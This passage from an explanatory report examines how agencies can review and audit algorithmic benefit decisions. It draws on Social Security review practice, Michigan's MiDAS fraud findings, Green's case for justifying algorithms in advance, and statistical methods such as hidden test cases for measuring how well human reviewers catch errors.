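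The pattern of splits can show whether the problem is an officer's work or the rule itself. If one officer is involved in far more splits than colleagues with similar files, the agency should look at that officer's work. If the splits cluster around one kind of case regardless of who reads it, the rule probably needs attention. Suppose the officers read 500 refusals that involve deposits from relatives. At the average rate, they would split on about 36, and chance alone would produce more than 50 splits only about 1% of the time. The agency could decide in advance to review the rule if there are more than 50.

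Such a cluster may mean that officers interpreted the manual differently, or that more of the refusals were wrong. Officers split more often on wrong refusals (42% in the example) than on correct ones (6%). Reading 20 of the split files and comparing the officers' reasons should show which explanation applies. If more of the refusals were wrong, the algorithm needs correcting.

Seeing similar files side by side may also be enough to make officers decide them more consistently. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had 643 people estimate apartment prices in New York and then review their answers. Some reviewed pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from most people. This group changed more estimates than people who reviewed one apartment at a time, and its final answers were more accurate and more alike. The method works without a record of the right answers, which makes it attractive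 for benefit claims. But it moves people towards the majority view, so it would spread a mistake that most officers shared.

If reviewers disagree because of a problem in the manual, the housing agency should fix that problem as well as decide the file. The Social Security Administration has a separate procedure for cases that raise a possible policy issue, so the analyst doesn't have to deal with it in a recommendation on one claim. The housing agency could similarly have its legal team write a rule on family loans, with examples of sufficient evidence. It should then apply that rule to earlier refusals based on relatives' deposits, including those on which both officers agreed. Officers will still differ on some matters of judgement, such as how far to trust an undated letter. For those, the agency needs an arbitrator or a default rule more than further guidance in the manual.

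## How far does administrative review practice carry over to algorithms?

Most of the practices the housing agency could borrow, such as Social Security's sampling and the Appeals Council's two signatures, began as checks on decisions made by people. An algorithm doesn't get tired or take bribes, but it can't notice that a rule is producing absurd results. Some of these practices therefore suit algorithms well, while others depend on assumptions about judges and officials that don't hold for software.

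### What carries over

The most useful practice to copy is keeping appeals, which correct individual decisions, separate from quality assurance, which looks for patterns across many decisions. ACUS, the federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, states that quality assurance is not mainly about correcting individual cases and that claimants cannot use it to challenge a decision. The housing agency needs both, because its appeals officers see only one claim at a time.

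Ho and colleagues describe how Social Security's Appeals Council grouped similar cases. It classified its reasons for sending cases back as 156 types of error, each with a numeric code. The agency then mapped errors by issue and office, and used the maps to plan training and propose clearer policies. The housing agency could use codes such as "loan counted as earnings" and record which version of the algorithm made each decision.

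It would also have to choose its reviewers. Ho and colleagues think reviewers need significant experience of the decisions in question, the respect of the people they review, and a willingness to judge independently. ACUS adds that they need enough time and should not fear for their jobs if they criticise someone's work. These criteria are hard to meet together because outsiders are usually more independent than insiders but know less.

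Agencies have tried several ways of reviewing decisions. At the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, supervisors review every appeal decision that staff attorneys draft. The Board of Veterans' Appeals used a separate team for review. Judges at the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' disputes, often read each other's drafts. Such peer review can meet less resistance because it doesn't come from management. In a field study of health inspectors, it made inspections more accurate and consistent. But it slows the work, and peers who all misunderstand a policy may approve one another's mistakes.

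Reviewers of an algorithm have no colleague to offend, but the manager who bought the system and the team that built it both have a stake in its record. A separate unit that reports to neither seems best for finding general faults. It would need experienced benefits officers, who know that a loan isn't income, and someone technical who can work out why the software treats it as income. ACUS also advises agencies to review the work of everyone with an important role in a decision, including support staff. For an algorithm, that would include the people who supply its data and those who translate the benefit rules into code.

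Where written reasons exist, they are as useful for checking software as for checking judges. Ho and colleagues point out that an adjudicator can reach the right result for the wrong reason and then make mistakes in other cases. If the woman had been ineligible on some other ground, her refusal would have been correct, and a reviewer who checked only the outcome would have missed the fault with loans.

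Fixed rules for disagreements also carry over. Social Security has a procedure that would suit disputes about a general fault. A judge can contest the Appeals Council's reasons for sending a case back, and if the two sides still disagree, two managers from each side meet to resolve it. The housing agency could let its developers contest a reviewer's findings in the same way, although a panel of four would need a rule for ties.

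### What changes when software decides

Human decision-makers differ from one another. Ho and colleagues cite a Social Security hearing office where one judge granted 89% of disability claims and another granted 19%, although both served the same population. A claimant who lost there might have won before a different judge, whereas the housing algorithm makes the same mistake about loans every time.

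Suppose this fault causes 500 of the 4,000 wrong refusals. If one in ten of those claimants asks for a review and officers notice 70% of the errors, the agency corrects 35 refusals and leaves 465 in place. The following year it wrongly refuses another 500, because overturning a decision doesn't change the software. Reversals don't reliably change people's behaviour either. By the early 2000s, Social Security had learned that the reasons for sending back judges' decisions stayed much the same over time. But one software repair applies to every later claim, and the agency can search its records for earlier claims affected by the same fault.

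An algorithm may also give the reviewer little to examine. A judge's decision sets out findings, so a reviewer can see which one was wrong, but the housing algorithm might produce only the words "undeclared earnings". A specialist can trace the algorithm's steps if it follows fixed rules. But a model trained on past cases may have no step that corresponds to a reason, in which case the officer has to work from the original documents.

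An algorithm can make far more decisions than human judges can. In 2018, about 1,500 Social Security judges disposed of more than 750,000 cases, or about 500 each. The Social Security Administration had earlier capped a judge's annual caseload at 960 to try to improve quality. An algorithm needs no such cap, so the limit becomes how many of its decisions reviewers have time to check.

Software can help reviewers catch errors. Social Security's Insight program checks draft decisions for more than 30 possible problems, such as a citation to a regulation that doesn't exist. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) suggests that such tools could let agencies evaluate every decision continuously instead of a small sample. But agencies would still need random samples to find new problems.

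Reviewers of algorithmic decisions often have less protection than the officials whose procedures they borrow. In the United States, administrative law judges have a "unique level of independence" from the agencies that employ them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Informal Administrative Adjudication*. The law forbids agencies to rate the judges' performance or pay them bonuses. A junior benefits officer who overturns many refusals lacks this protection from a manager with a target to meet. Even with it, many Social Security judges told congressional auditors that demands for output made their decisions less accurate. The housing agency could reduce the pressure on its officers by keeping their override rates out of their appraisals.

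### Fresh and deferential review

In fresh (*de novo*) review, the reviewer decides the case as if nobody had decided it before. In deferential review, the reviewer upholds the first decision unless there is a specified ground for overturning it, such as its being clearly wrong. Suppose the woman's loan letter is undated. An officer reviewing afresh would pay her if the letter seemed more likely genuine than not. A deferential officer would uphold the refusal if a sensible person could have doubted the letter.

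Ho and colleagues argue that no single standard suits every agency, because errors do more harm in some agencies than in others. Fresh review sets a stricter test, but it takes more work and may replace one reasonable opinion with another. They suggest starting from what an appeal court would do. But if the court defers to the agency on the facts, the agency's own reviewers may need to decide those facts afresh to treat everyone equally.

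That advice concerns human adjudicators. Reviewers usually defer to a judge because the judge heard the witnesses, knows the field or has discretion under the law. The woman gave no testimony to the housing algorithm, and the officer can see everything in her file that the algorithm used. Deferring to the algorithm therefore needs a different justification, most obviously a good track record.

A calculation shows the value of that record. When 4% of refusals are wrong, an officer's objection is right about 49% of the time, so the agency can reasonably ask for more than the officer's impression. If 85% of a system's findings were wrong, the same officer's objections would be right more than 99% of the time. Even the findings that the officer accepted would be wrong 64% of the time, so an agency that deferred to the system would mostly be upholding wrong findings.

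The record must also come from similar cases. An algorithm that is right about 96% of all refusals may be wrong about every family loan. And the agency has to measure the record with fresh review, because deferential reviewers would let some errors pass and make the algorithm look better than it is. Even an excellent record does not justify deferring to the algorithm about a document it never received.

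### Michigan's fraud findings

An error rate of 85% is plausible. In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS, which could find that someone had committed benefit fraud and impose a penalty without staff involvement. *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a Michigan Supreme Court decision, describes how the agency told one claimant, Grant Bauserman, in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency intercepted his tax refund in June 2015, before it had resolved his protest. It declared its findings void at the end of September and later returned his money. Correcting this one case took almost ten months, even though Bauserman had followed the procedure.

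Most people didn't appeal, and appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015, or about 7%. The agency eventually reviewed the others and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency first made the finding | Unappealed cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
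| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The total was 43,928 reversals, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Some sources give a higher figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier, partial review of 22,427 cases that the Associated Press (2017) reported that January.

Some people still owed money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. In others, it had misread their wages. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. The employer reports $6,000 for the quarter. Averaging that over 13 weeks makes it look as if the person earned about $460 every week, including the weeks without work.

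By May 2017, the agency had reviewed about half of the cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. The same fault, averaged quarterly wages, featured in 72% of those reversals, or almost 5,000 cases, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency might have found these cases together if it had searched for the fault.

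The findings were unreliable even when investigators were involved. The difference between 44% and 85% doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the cases sent to them may have differed from the rest. The agency was also reviewing its own findings under political pressure, so its reversal rates are not an independent measure of error.

The class-wide review came in stages. The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015 and reviewed more than 20,000 computer-only cases in 2016. In January 2017 it extended the review to cases with staff involvement, which Congressman Sander Levin had raised concerns about (*UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017)). That month, a federal judge approved an agreement that halted collection from everyone with a fraud finding from the period. The Associated Press reported that the state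 could resume collecting from a person only after staff had individually reviewed and affirmed the finding and sent a new notice. People in the class therefore no longer had to complain to stop the state from taking their money.

The agency refunded more than $20.8 million. It also promised to obtain wage records that would let it assign earnings to particular weeks, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). These steps addressed the cause of the wage errors as well as the individual findings.

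Compensation took longer and reached fewer people. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages for the alleged breach of their right to due process. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,200 people shared it (Bridge Michigan, 2024), although the agency put the number wrongly accused at about 40,000. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains that only some of the accused had paid money or lost tax refunds without a chance to be heard. People also had to sue within six months of losing their property, and one of the three named plaintiffs had missed that deadline.

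### Green's case for justifying the algorithm first

A test on a few dozen past claims whose correct outcomes were already known would probably have exposed MiDAS's errors before anyone was accused. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments should have to produce such evidence before they use an algorithm. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

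Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Agencies often adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to spot the algorithms' mistakes, which can be harder than making the original decision. In the research Green cites, people often follow bad advice and override good advice.

The other objection is that human oversight makes poor systems look safe and shifts blame to the people who operate them. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green also criticises a Wisconsin ruling that let judges consult a risk score in sentencing. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is only worth using if it may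 change a sentence, and in that case the judge's discretion doesn't remove the concerns about its accuracy.

The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too sweeping. The law students who checked default judgments caught most of their AI assistant's mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point to large gaps in the research, but they find that AI aids have had little or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions, which doesn't suggest that judges simply obey them. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A benefits officer more often checks whether the algorithm applied a rule correctly, and a letter in the file may settle that. Human review can still give false reassurance, because the agency can truthfully say that a person reviewed every refusal, including the wrong ones that its officers missed.

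Green's alternative has two stages. In the first, the agency must publish a written case for using the algorithm. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. If the decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it requires little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. In intermediate cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would also have to test human oversight, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners, and monitor it after launch.

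In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the case and decides whether to approve it. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Under this scheme, Michigan could hardly have let MiDAS decide whether someone meant to deceive the state, since that calls for judgement and MiDAS did it badly. The housing agency might get approval to automate adding up declared income, but not deciding whether a deposit is a loan. Prior approval has limits, because short laboratory tests can't show how officers will behave after a year, and a council can approve a bad system. Green acknowledges that the problem of good public participation is still unsolved.

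### What individual review still provides

Institutional approval can't replace individual review, because approval concerns how a system performs across many cases. An algorithm that gets 99% of refusals right might well deserve approval, but it would still be wrong about 1,000 of every 100,000 claimants it refuses. Claimants with unusual circumstances, such as a loan repaid in instalments by a relative, need someone to look at their own evidence. *Better together*, an article on fairness and the AI Act, lists a person's ability to bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances among the main arguments for human oversight. It finds, however, that the Act only partly turns such hopes into rules.

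Individual review also supports people's right to be heard. The Michigan plaintiffs complained that the state had taken their property without meaningful notice or an opportunity to respond. That complaint would have mattered even if MiDAS had been accurate. The agency upheld 15% of the computer-only findings, and some of the people affected by those may never have had a proper chance to respond.

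Perceived fairness also matters. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 participants, which found that people see machine adjudication as less fair than human judging. But an agency shouldn't add a token reviewer only to make its decisions seem fair, because claimants who trust the review may decide not to appeal.

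Green doesn't propose to abandon human oversight, so the two approaches are compatible. The agency can justify and test the algorithm in advance and still give each claimant access to an officer with the time and authority to change the result.

Recent proposals for courts combine them in a similar way. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) argues that judges may lack full control over the software they use and shouldn't bear sole responsibility for it. It recommends dedicated bodies to oversee both the design of these systems and the review of their use. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) concludes that overseeing high-risk systems under the AI Act is too big a task for the judges who use them, and proposes another way to involve judges. Both papers make legal arguments, and neither tests a working oversight body. Still, if the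 task is too big for judges, agencies shouldn't leave it to junior benefits officers who have 20 minutes per file.

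## How can an organisation tell whether its review works?

The share of decisions that reviewers change is the easiest figure to collect, but by itself it is weak evidence of whether review works. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). That could mean the system was nearly always right or that the officers seldom questioned it. The housing officers accept a similar share of the algorithm's refusals, 94.3%, yet they notice most of the errors.

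Frequent changes to an algorithm's decisions don't prove that review works either. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect deception with help from a model that was right 90% of the time. They were right only 76% of the time, so they would have done better by always following the model. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, participants rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

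Regulators nevertheless treat constant agreement as a warning sign. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the UK regulator's early view that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. These reviewers' decisions may legally count as solely automated. Guidance from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, also recommends flagging routine agreement and analysing why reviewers accept or reject outputs. Both UK conditions matter, because an officer who agrees with a good algorithm 99% of the time may still have read every file.

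### Correcting the objection rate

The housing officers object to 5.7% of refusals, although only 4% are wrong. Very different situations could produce the same 5.7%.

| Refusals that are wrong | Wrong refusals noticed | Correct refusals objected to | Errors missed per 100,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 5.7% | 0 |
| 4% | 70% | 3% | 1,200 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.8% | 5,000 |

To tell them apart, the agency needs to know how its officers perform on wrong and correct refusals separately. Let *q* be the objection rate, *d* the detection rate (the share of wrong refusals noticed) and *f* the false-objection rate. If a share *p* of refusals is wrong, then *q* = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*. Solving for *p* gives

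*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

In the example, this is (0.0568 − 0.03) / (0.70 − 0.03), or 0.04.

The estimate depends heavily on *f* because most refusals are correct. If the agency wrongly believed that *f* was 2%, it would estimate that 5.4% of refusals were wrong, and if it believed *f* was 4%, it would estimate 2.5%. A ten-point error in the detection rate would matter less, changing the estimate to 3.5% or 4.7%, depending on the direction of the error. The agency therefore has to test its officers on correct refusals as well as wrong ones, and it needs about 1,100 correct refusals to measure an *f* of 3% to within one percentage point.

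Measuring both rates also separates ability from caution. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, approach oversight through signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well people can tell errors from correct outputs and how readily they object. Its usual measure of ability is

*d′* = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. An officer who notices 70% of errors and wrongly objects to 3% of correct refusals has a *d′* of 2.4. So does one who notices 85% and wrongly objects to about 9%. The second officer isn't better at spotting errors, only quicker to object.

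### Hidden test cases

The most direct way to measure how often officers catch wrong decisions is to put cases with known answers in their ordinary queue. The agency could take claims that it has correctly decided to pay, attach a false refusal and see whether officers object. It must remove these cases before any letter goes out.

If officers notice 70 of 100 hidden wrong refusals, the margin of error is about nine points, so the true rate is probably between 61% and 79%. That is precise enough to judge the office as a whole, but not to compare its 21 officers, because each would see only about five of the cases.

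Airports have for years used hidden tests called threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport. It calculated reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. On average, 125 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression. A reliability of 0.8 took 214 tests, and 0.9 took 481. The paper recommends at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone's job. If the same numbers held for housing officers, each would need about 71 hours to complete 214 tests.

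Screeners who noticed more of the projected images also did better when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint, so the scores had some predictive value. But the screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the images. Earlier research had found that about a third of the images at one airport looked unrealistic. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had seen the same images before. An agency that reused its test files would also be unsure whether rising scores meant that its reviewers had improved.

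Tests can also leave out the hardest errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People might find different errors hard, but the housing agency should include in its tests some files with a missing document, such as a loan letter that the claimant mentions.

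### Recent measurements of detection and false objections

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces that commercial face recognition software had treated as matches. The reviewers noticed between 79% and 91% of the false matches, depending on the software's security setting. They also rejected about a third of the true matches, if "not sure" counts as a rejection. If housing officers objected to a third of correct refusals, they would make about 32,000 false objections a year.

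That rate may overstate how well reviewers do in real work, because nine of the 12 pairs each person saw showed different people, which may have encouraged them to answer "different". The comparison between settings is more useful. A stricter setting lets through fewer false matches, but the people in those that remain look more alike, and reviewers noticed fewer of them. Reviewers' performance also differed between algorithms that were about equally accurate. An agency that updates its software therefore cannot assume that its reviewers' earlier detection rate still holds, even if the new version makes fewer mistakes.

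Reviewers don't always correct the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos and then saw an AI's scores, 26 of which were deliberately wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. However, they changed their own scores after only 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the correct scores. These experts were revising earlier judgements, so keeping a score could be the right response to a bad suggestion. A benefits officer who notices an error but still signs the refusal hasn't helped the applicant, so the agency should count that case as missed.

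How much reviewers do is also a poor way to tell whether they catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote software. They ran tests and inspected the output but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. If a log shows that an officer had the bank records open for 15 minutes, the organisation still can't tell whether the officer understood the two deposits.

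### Second readings and appeals

Hidden cases show only whether officers catch the errors that someone thought to plant. To find others, the agency can have a second group of officers review a random sample of real files without seeing the first conclusion. The sample must include refusals that the first officer let stand, because these contain all the missed errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of cases where reviewers agreed for this reason, and requiring reviewers to document their reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing.

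Suppose a careful panel determines the right answer for 300 of the officers' 5,680 objections and 1,000 of the 94,320 refusals they let stand. It should find that about 148 of the objections were justified and about 13 of the other refusals were wrong. Scaled up to the whole year, this means the officers caught about 2,800 errors and missed about 1,200, a detection rate of 70%. Because the estimate of missed errors is based on only about 13 cases, chance could put the detection rate estimate anywhere from about 60% to 84%.

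A single second officer couldn't replace the panel. That officer would notice about nine of the 13 missed errors but would also object to about 30 correct refusals, so most of the disagreements would be the second officer's mistakes. The panel should also include people from outside the office, who are less likely to share the office's misunderstandings.

Appeals provide a further check if the agency links each result to the officer who first read the file. If one in ten of the 1,200 people with missed errors asked for another review, and reviewers again noticed 70% of the errors, the agency would learn of 84 of them, so appeals give only a minimum count. Some successful appeals will also rest on a letter the first officer never had. In those cases the agency failed to collect evidence, and the officer may have read the file well.

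Because people with good grounds may never appeal, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also testing whether the procedure is accessible and tracking how often the same problem returns.

### When the right answer is disputed

All these methods need somebody to decide which refusals were wrong. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions by a clinical AI, all of which the researchers had picked out as errors. The annotators' agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.28 on whether each decision contained an error and 0.04, barely better than chance, on whether it was unacceptable.

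Researchers often solve this problem by discarding doubtful cases. Dong, Lin and Lee dropped eight of the 34 scores they had altered, because experts had no clear consensus or spotting the error required outside knowledge. The remaining test was fairer, but probably easier than the experts' usual work. A housing test with only clear cases would likewise overstate how well officers handle undated letters.

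Mistakes in the answer key also distort the result. If one in ten of the refusals labelled wrong were correct, officers who notice 70% of errors would appear to notice only 63%.

The agency could use two sets of cases. The first would contain refusals with a clear answer, such as those a tribunal has overturned on the same evidence or those several experienced officers independently considered wrong. The agency would calculate detection and false-objection rates from this set alone. The second would contain disputed cases, and the agency would check whether officers found the relevant documents, applied the right rule and gave a defensible reason. The EDPS similarly advises giving reviewers criteria for a good decision where no clear right answer exists. For the undated letter, the best response may be to ask the woman for the bank record of the original loan before deciding.

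### The UK regulator's audit expectations

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit material on AI, turns many of these ideas into records that an organisation should keep. The ICO expects a written test plan that sets out the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable level of error. It also expects organisations to report the results to senior management, log each override with the reasons for it, give reviewers manageable caseloads and make them independent enough to influence senior decisions.

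The ICO does not prescribe the numbers. The housing agency might plan to test 400 random refusals a month, aim for a 70% detection rate and investigate if the estimated share of wrong refusals exceeds 5%. It should record its reasons for these choices before it sees any results, so that no manager can relax the 5% limit after a bad month. At 20 minutes a file, an officer can manage at most 24 files in an eight-hour day, and fewer if they also attend training and write reasons.

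Organisations should also be able to recheck decisions if a reviewer has gone wrong. With 21 officers, each reads about 4,760 refusals a year and would be expected to object to about 270. If files are assigned at random, an officer would rarely make fewer than 230 objections by chance. One who makes only 100 may be careless or unusually good at avoiding false objections, and the agency can use hidden cases to find out which. If that officer noticed only 20% of errors, they missed about 150 wrong refusals, and the agency should have someone else reread the files.

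The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. Its wording is unclear, but the exercise seems meant to test whether reviewers challenge the AI when they should. The agency could submit an invented claim in which a loan repayment looks like wages and follow it from the application form to the final letter. This would also test whether the loan letter reaches the officer, which a prepared file placed in the queue cannot do.

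The audit page's recommendations are not separate legal duties, and the page still cites Article 22, which the UK replaced in February 2026. A more formal statutory code is coming, but Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* predicts that it will not take effect until 2027.

### Changing the procedure in response

Test results are useful only if they can change how the agency works. It could agree in advance on responses such as these.

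| Finding | First response |
|---|---|
| The objection rate jumps | Enlarge the random sample and repeat the hidden tests |
| Officers miss different errors | Allow more time or add a second reviewer |
| Officers miss the same errors | Rewrite the rule, retrain officers and recheck earlier refusals |
| One officer misses far more than the others | Review that officer's files again |
| The estimated error rate exceeds the tolerance | Suspend the algorithm for the affected cases |

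Suppose the objection rate rises from 5.7% to 10% after a software update. If the officers still perform as before, the formula implies that 10.4% of refusals are now wrong. But if the update has made them more suspicious and their false-objection rate has risen to 7.5%, the share of wrong refusals is still 4%. Before blaming the software, the agency can find out which explanation is right by retesting the officers on cases where the right answer is known, including correct refusals.

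The same tests can show whether a second reviewer is worth the cost. Suppose the agency gives two officers the same 100 wrong refusals, and each notices 70. If only nine get past both officers, the second officer adds 21 corrections. If 20 get past both, the second adds ten, and the agency should look at what those 20 files have in common.

When officers miss errors, the agency also has to ask why. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only with the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the right intentions. More training would not help an officer who lacks knowledge because they cannot open the bank records, or one who may no longer be able to concentrate after reading refusals for seven hours.

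Suspending an algorithm takes less evidence than clearing it. In Michigan, the agency later reversed 85% of the computer-only fraud findings, so a random sample of 20 files would have contained about 17 wrong ones. That would have been enough to justify suspending the system. Finding no errors in 20 files, however, would be only weak evidence that an algorithm is accurate.

The ICO suggests planning a fallback, such as manual or partly manual processing, and agreeing how long it will last while developers fix the fault. The housing agency's 21 officers have time only to read the refusals, so they could not decide every claim by hand. But if only refusals based on deposits from relatives were faulty, and there were 1,500 of those a year, officers could decide them in about 500 hours while the algorithm handled the rest.

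### Meeting the target without improving decisions

When managers reward a measure, people may improve the figure without improving the decisions, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals did by counting errors leniently. A quota for overrides would be especially harmful. If the housing officers had to object to 10% of refusals, they could reach the target by adding 4,320 objections at random. These would correct about 55 more wrong refusals and add about 4,265 false objections. A target for detection alone is just as easy to meet, because an officer can catch every wrong refusal by objecting to every refusal.

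The agency should therefore report detection and false objections together, replace test files regularly, and keep their contents from the officers and their managers. It should also compare the scores with evidence that officers can't easily influence, such as the panel's findings on random files. If officers catch 90% of the errors hidden in test files but the panel's findings imply that they catch only 60% of real ones, the agency should trust the panel's figure and write harder tests.
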